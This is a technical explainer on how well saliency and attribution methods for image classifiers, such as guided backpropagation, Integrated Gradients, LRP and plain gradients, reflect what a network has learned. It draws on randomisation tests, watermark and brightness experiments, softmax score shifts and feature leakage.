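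In a deep network with random weights, the plain gradient is noise, but guided backpropagation still shows the picture. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why. Let y be a small patch of the picture and w a filter whose weights are random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation c. The backward pass returns only the filters that respond to the patch, which means those with w · y > 0. On average they contribute

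E[w · 1(w · y > 0)] = (c / √(2π)) · y / ‖y‖

where 1(…) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is the patch itself, apart from its scale. Responding filters can differ from y in any direction, and these differences cancel, but they all have a positive component along y, which remains.

Guided backpropagation sets negative derivatives from the layers above to zero, so each filter it adds to the map has a positive factor. The average factor is about the same for every class, so the map is a copy of the picture whichever class the user asks about. In the plain gradient, the factors are positive and negative equally often, so positive and negative copies of the picture cancel and leave noise.

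Training changes this only partly. The first layer of a trained network responds mainly to edges, so flat patches drop out and outlines remain. Later convolutional layers remove more of the background. Nie and colleagues used VGG-16's trained weights in its convolutional layers and random weights in the layers above. The guided backpropagation map was almost the same as for the fully trained network. They also made a barely noticeable change to a photograph of a panda that caused the network to label it "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

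This suggests that in snowy pictures, guided backpropagation will tend to mark the animal's outline, tracks and twigs, and leave smooth snow dark, whatever the classifier uses. A watermark will usually show up because it has sharp edges. The maps do depend partly on training, however, since they helped identify some of the networks trained with printed numbers.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

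*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the result of a randomisation test depends on the pictures. The maps of a trained and a random network may look alike simply because a photograph with one bird in the middle contains little else to mark. The paper therefore uses pictures that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains networks for which only one of them determines the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation marked the object that determined the label, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. Since both methods pass this version of the test, it gives no reason to prefer either.

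This is compatible with Nie and colleagues' explanation. A network that can classify the images without using shape can learn convolutional filters that discard it, and guided backpropagation then shows what those filters keep. The method would still be a poor guide when the same filters contribute to both the wolf and husky scores, because its maps hardly differ between classes.

Another repetition mostly supports the original results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified in the backward pass reacted to random weights. For Integrated Gradients on an Inception network, the rank correlation fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was random. The paper also notes that one result depends on how the program draws the random weights.

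The 2018 paper claims less than its critics might suggest. It presents the tests as a way to rule out methods for certain tasks, not as a final verdict on any of them. Passing the tests proves little, because a program that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would also pass. A method also has to react to much smaller differences than the one between a trained and a random network. For example, two good wolf classifiers may have nearly the same filters and differ only in whether the last layers give any weight to snow.

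### A watermark in every map

*Feature salience*, the 2026 study which found that attributions followed brightness and contrast, tested this smaller difference directly. Its researchers took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and put a translucent white logo with text near the top of some of them. They made three versions of the collection and trained 25 small convolutional networks on each. The table gives the average AUC of these networks on new pictures from all three versions:

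| Watermark in the training pictures | AUC, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats marked | AUC, half of each marked | AUC, none marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| on half of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| on none | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The first group of networks relied on the watermark, because their AUC dropped when the watermark was no longer associated with dogs. The second group did about equally well on all three versions, so the watermark had little effect on their predictions.

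The researchers then added the watermark to every test picture and compared the maps of pictures with and without it. They used DeconvNet, Integrated Gradients, two variants of LRP and Gradient SHAP, a close relative of expected gradients. Their measure was

RIW = average attribution in the watermarked area / average attribution in the whole picture

The relative importance of the watermark (RIW) was around 1 for pictures without the watermark and around 2 for pictures with it, for all five methods and all three groups of networks.

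The next table covers only the first two groups. It shows how much of the variation in RIW depended on whether the picture had a watermark, and how much on whether the network had learned to rely on it:

| Method | Explained by the picture | Explained by the training |
|---|---|---|
| DeconvNet | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| LRP, ε-rule | 70% | 3% |
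| LRP, αβ-rule | 67% | 3% |
| edge detector, no network | 39% | 0% |
| the picture itself as its own map | 51% | 0% |

The last column somewhat understates the effect of training. If the picture accounts for 70% of the variation, at most 30% is left for anything else, and 2 of those 30 percentage points is about 7%, which is still very little. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant for every method, so the maps contained some information about what the networks had learned, but nobody could see it in a single map.

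The third group, trained without the watermark, had the highest values. The researchers treat this as further evidence that the maps do not reflect what a network has learned. But these networks did worse on marked pictures than on clean ones, so the watermark must have affected their scores, and a faithful map might well highlight it. The comparison between the first two groups is more convincing.

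A network may have a legitimate use for a watermark. Suppose a fur pixel has the value p = a + m, where a is the brightness of the fur and m is what the watermark adds, and a neighbouring pixel that would otherwise be black has the value q = m. The network can recover the brightness of the fur by computing p − q = a. The derivative of this difference is 1 with respect to p and −1 with respect to q, so the saliency map marks both pixels, although q contains no information about the animal. Statisticians call q a suppressor. Snow could have the same role if a network used it to judge how bright the light was and corrected the colour of the fur accordingly. The map would accurately show that the network uses the snow, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network recognises wolves by it.

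The second group had lower values than the third, which had no watermarks to correct for. If suppressors were the main explanation, the second group's values should have been clearly higher.

### Brightness and the meaning of zero

To separate the effect of brightness from that of edges, the researchers repeated the experiment with inverted pixel values, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks classified them about as well as before. Gradient SHAP and the ε-rule now gave the watermarked area less attribution with the watermark than without it. Integrated Gradients did the same for the two groups trained on marked pictures. DeconvNet and the αβ-rule still gave the area more attribution when the watermark was present, which suggests that they respond mainly to edges.

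This is largely the baseline problem described earlier. With the usual baseline of zero, inverting the pixel values changes the baseline from black to white, so a white watermark hardly differs from it. For these methods, the experiment is more a measure of how strongly the arbitrary choice of baseline affects the map than a sign that they ignore the network.

A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, stored as hue, lightness and saturation. For one group of networks, the researchers darkened half the animal pictures and brightened half the vehicle pictures. These networks had an AUC of 0.968 on similar pictures but only 0.643 when lightness no longer went with the class. For every attribution method except DeconvNet, the share of attribution on the lightness values followed the brightness of the test picture, whether or not the network had learned to use lightness.

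Given these results, white snow with a sharp border is likely to stand out in maps from several of these methods even if the classifier ignores it. A watermark or snowfield that is bright in the map is therefore only a possible cue. To find out whether the classifier uses it, a person has to remove it from the image and check the prediction.

*Feature salience* names the horse pictures with source tags as a case to re-examine. That finding also rests on edited pictures, and the maps highlighted the tag for only one of the two classifiers. If the maps had only followed the picture's brightness, they would have highlighted the tag for both. The 2026 experiments used one type of small network and did not test the plain gradient or Grad-CAM, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to those methods.

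### Adding the same amount to both scores

Even an exact gradient can mark snow that plays no part in the prediction, if it is the gradient of a class score. Srinivas and Fleuret prove this with the argument that any function g of the picture can be added to all the scores. For the probability of class c, the common factor cancels:

exp(S_c + g) / Σ_k exp(S_k + g) = exp(g) · exp(S_c) / (exp(g) · Σ_k exp(S_k)) = P_c

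Take a classifier that ignores snow, with a wolf score of 3a and a husky score of 1 − a, where a is the brightness of the animal. Now add 5s to both, where s is the brightness of the snow. For a picture with s = 0.9 and a = 0.4:

| | Original classifier | With 5s added to both scores |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf score | 1.2 | 5.7 |
| Husky score | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| Probability of wolf | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Gradient of the wolf score (snow, animal) | 0, 3 | 5, 3 |
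| Gradient of the husky score (snow, animal) | 0, −1 | 5, −1 |
| Gradient of wolf score minus husky score | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |

The map of the wolf score is dark on the snow for the first classifier and brightest there for the second, although the two agree on every picture. The 5 could be any other number, as Lerma and Lucas also point out. The gradient of the difference is the same for both classifiers, because

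∇(S_wolf + g) − ∇(S_husky + g) = ∇S_wolf − ∇S_husky

Such a map shows what favours "wolf" over "husky", which is usually what someone looking for dataset bias wants to know. If the classifier has 1,000 classes, the user has to choose which class to compare with, and different choices can give different maps.

Intervention tests have the same weakness if they measure a class score. Removing the snow from the picture lowers the second classifier's wolf score from 5.7 to 1.2 but leaves the probability at 0.65. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend that pixel-deletion tests record the change in probability or accuracy.

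In the altered network from *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, heat maps based on pre-softmax scores tended to mark the upper left corner, whatever the picture's class.

For their experiments with better and worse implicit models of each class, Srinivas and Fleuret trained networks on small pictures from 100 classes with an additional term in the loss. To see what the gradients contained, they changed random images step by step to raise a class score, then asked another network to name the class:

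| Training | Accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| better model of the pictures | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| worse model of the pictures | 74.9% | 16.4% |

The accuracies were within six percentage points of each other, but the gradients were very different. The gradients of the network in the second row were even better than the ordinary network's own gradients at finding pixels that the ordinary network did not need. This is hard to explain if a gradient map shows mainly how a particular network tells classes apart. The researchers advise against using score gradients for explanations at all. For two classes, taking the difference seems a less drastic way to fix this particular fault.

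### Different maps for the same prediction

Using the difference between two scores doesn't protect a saliency map from every change that leaves the predictions the same. Adding 0.001 · sin(10,000 · s) to the wolf score alone changes that score by at most 0.001, but can change its derivative with respect to the snow, s, by up to 10. Srinivas and Fleuret use this kind of ripple to show that gradients of the loss are unreliable too.

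A small change to the picture can also change the map a lot. In the two-input classifier from earlier sections, S = 4·ReLU(s) − 4·ReLU(s − 0.5) + a, raising the snow brightness s from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score by only 0.04, but the score's derivative with respect to s drops from 4 to 0. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017), which Srinivas and Fleuret cite on this problem, shows that nearly identical pictures can have very different maps.

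In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) changed how pictures were encoded. They subtracted 1 from every pixel value and adjusted the constants in the network's first layer to compensate, so every prediction stayed the same. The plain gradient maps also stayed the same, but the gradient times input maps changed. For example, if the derivative at a snow pixel is 2, shifting the pixel's value from 0.9 to −0.1 changes its attribution from 1.8 to −0.2. Integrated Gradients maps also changed when the baseline was zero, but not when it was a black picture in the new encoding.

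### Where the animal could have been

A gradient map may also mark snow because the animal could have stood there. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether pixels with larger gradients really matter more to the prediction. For each picture, they kept only the pixels with the largest gradients and blacked out the rest. They did the same with the smallest gradients, then trained a new network on each version and compared the two:

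DiffROAR = accuracy with the top pixels − accuracy with the bottom pixels

If accuracy were 70% with the top 10% of pixels and 50% with the bottom 10%, the value would be 20 percentage points. A random ranking gives zero on average, and a negative value means the map ranks the less useful pixels higher.

The researchers used four image datasets. An ordinary small network trained on house numbers had positive values throughout, but some other ordinary networks violated the assumption badly. Networks made robust by adversarial training satisfied it fairly consistently.

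This measure can miss a map that marks pixels the original network did not use, because it only shows whether a newly trained network can use them. If snow often appears in the dataset's pictures labeled "wolf", a map that wrongly marks the snow would score well.

Shah and colleagues therefore also made pictures in which they knew which part determined the class. Each picture had two blocks, stacked in random order. One block held a handwritten digit, which determined the class, and the other held a square with two diagonals, which was the same in every picture. The gradient maps of ordinary networks marked both blocks, while those of robust networks marked only the digit.

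Shah and colleagues call this fault feature leakage, because a map marks places that matter in other pictures. Suppose, for example, that the score for a class is t + b, where t and b measure the evidence for that class in the top and bottom blocks. With a clear digit at the top and the square below, t = 1 and b = 0. The derivative of the score is 1 with respect to both t and b, because a digit in the bottom block would have counted just as much. They prove that leakage also occurs in a simplified version of their task, for networks with a single, extremely wide hidden layer.

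Animals appear in different places in photographs, so a classifier that detects a wolf's muzzle anywhere in the frame may be sensitive to changes in empty snow where a muzzle could have been. Its map would mark the snow even though the classifier recognises wolves by their faces. Gradient times input avoids this error in the example, where it gives 1 for the top and 0 for the bottom. But in a real photograph it would multiply the derivatives by the brightness of the snow, so it could still mark the snow.

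Robust training probably helps because it discourages a network from responding to weak evidence of a feature. If the score stays flat until the evidence in a block passes 0.4, small changes to the empty block don't affect the score, so the derivative there is zero, while the derivative for the block with the digit stays nonzero.

Robust training can't show whether a network already in use relies on snow, because it produces a different network, which may rely on snow more or less than the original. Any cue found in the robust network still has to be tested on the original.
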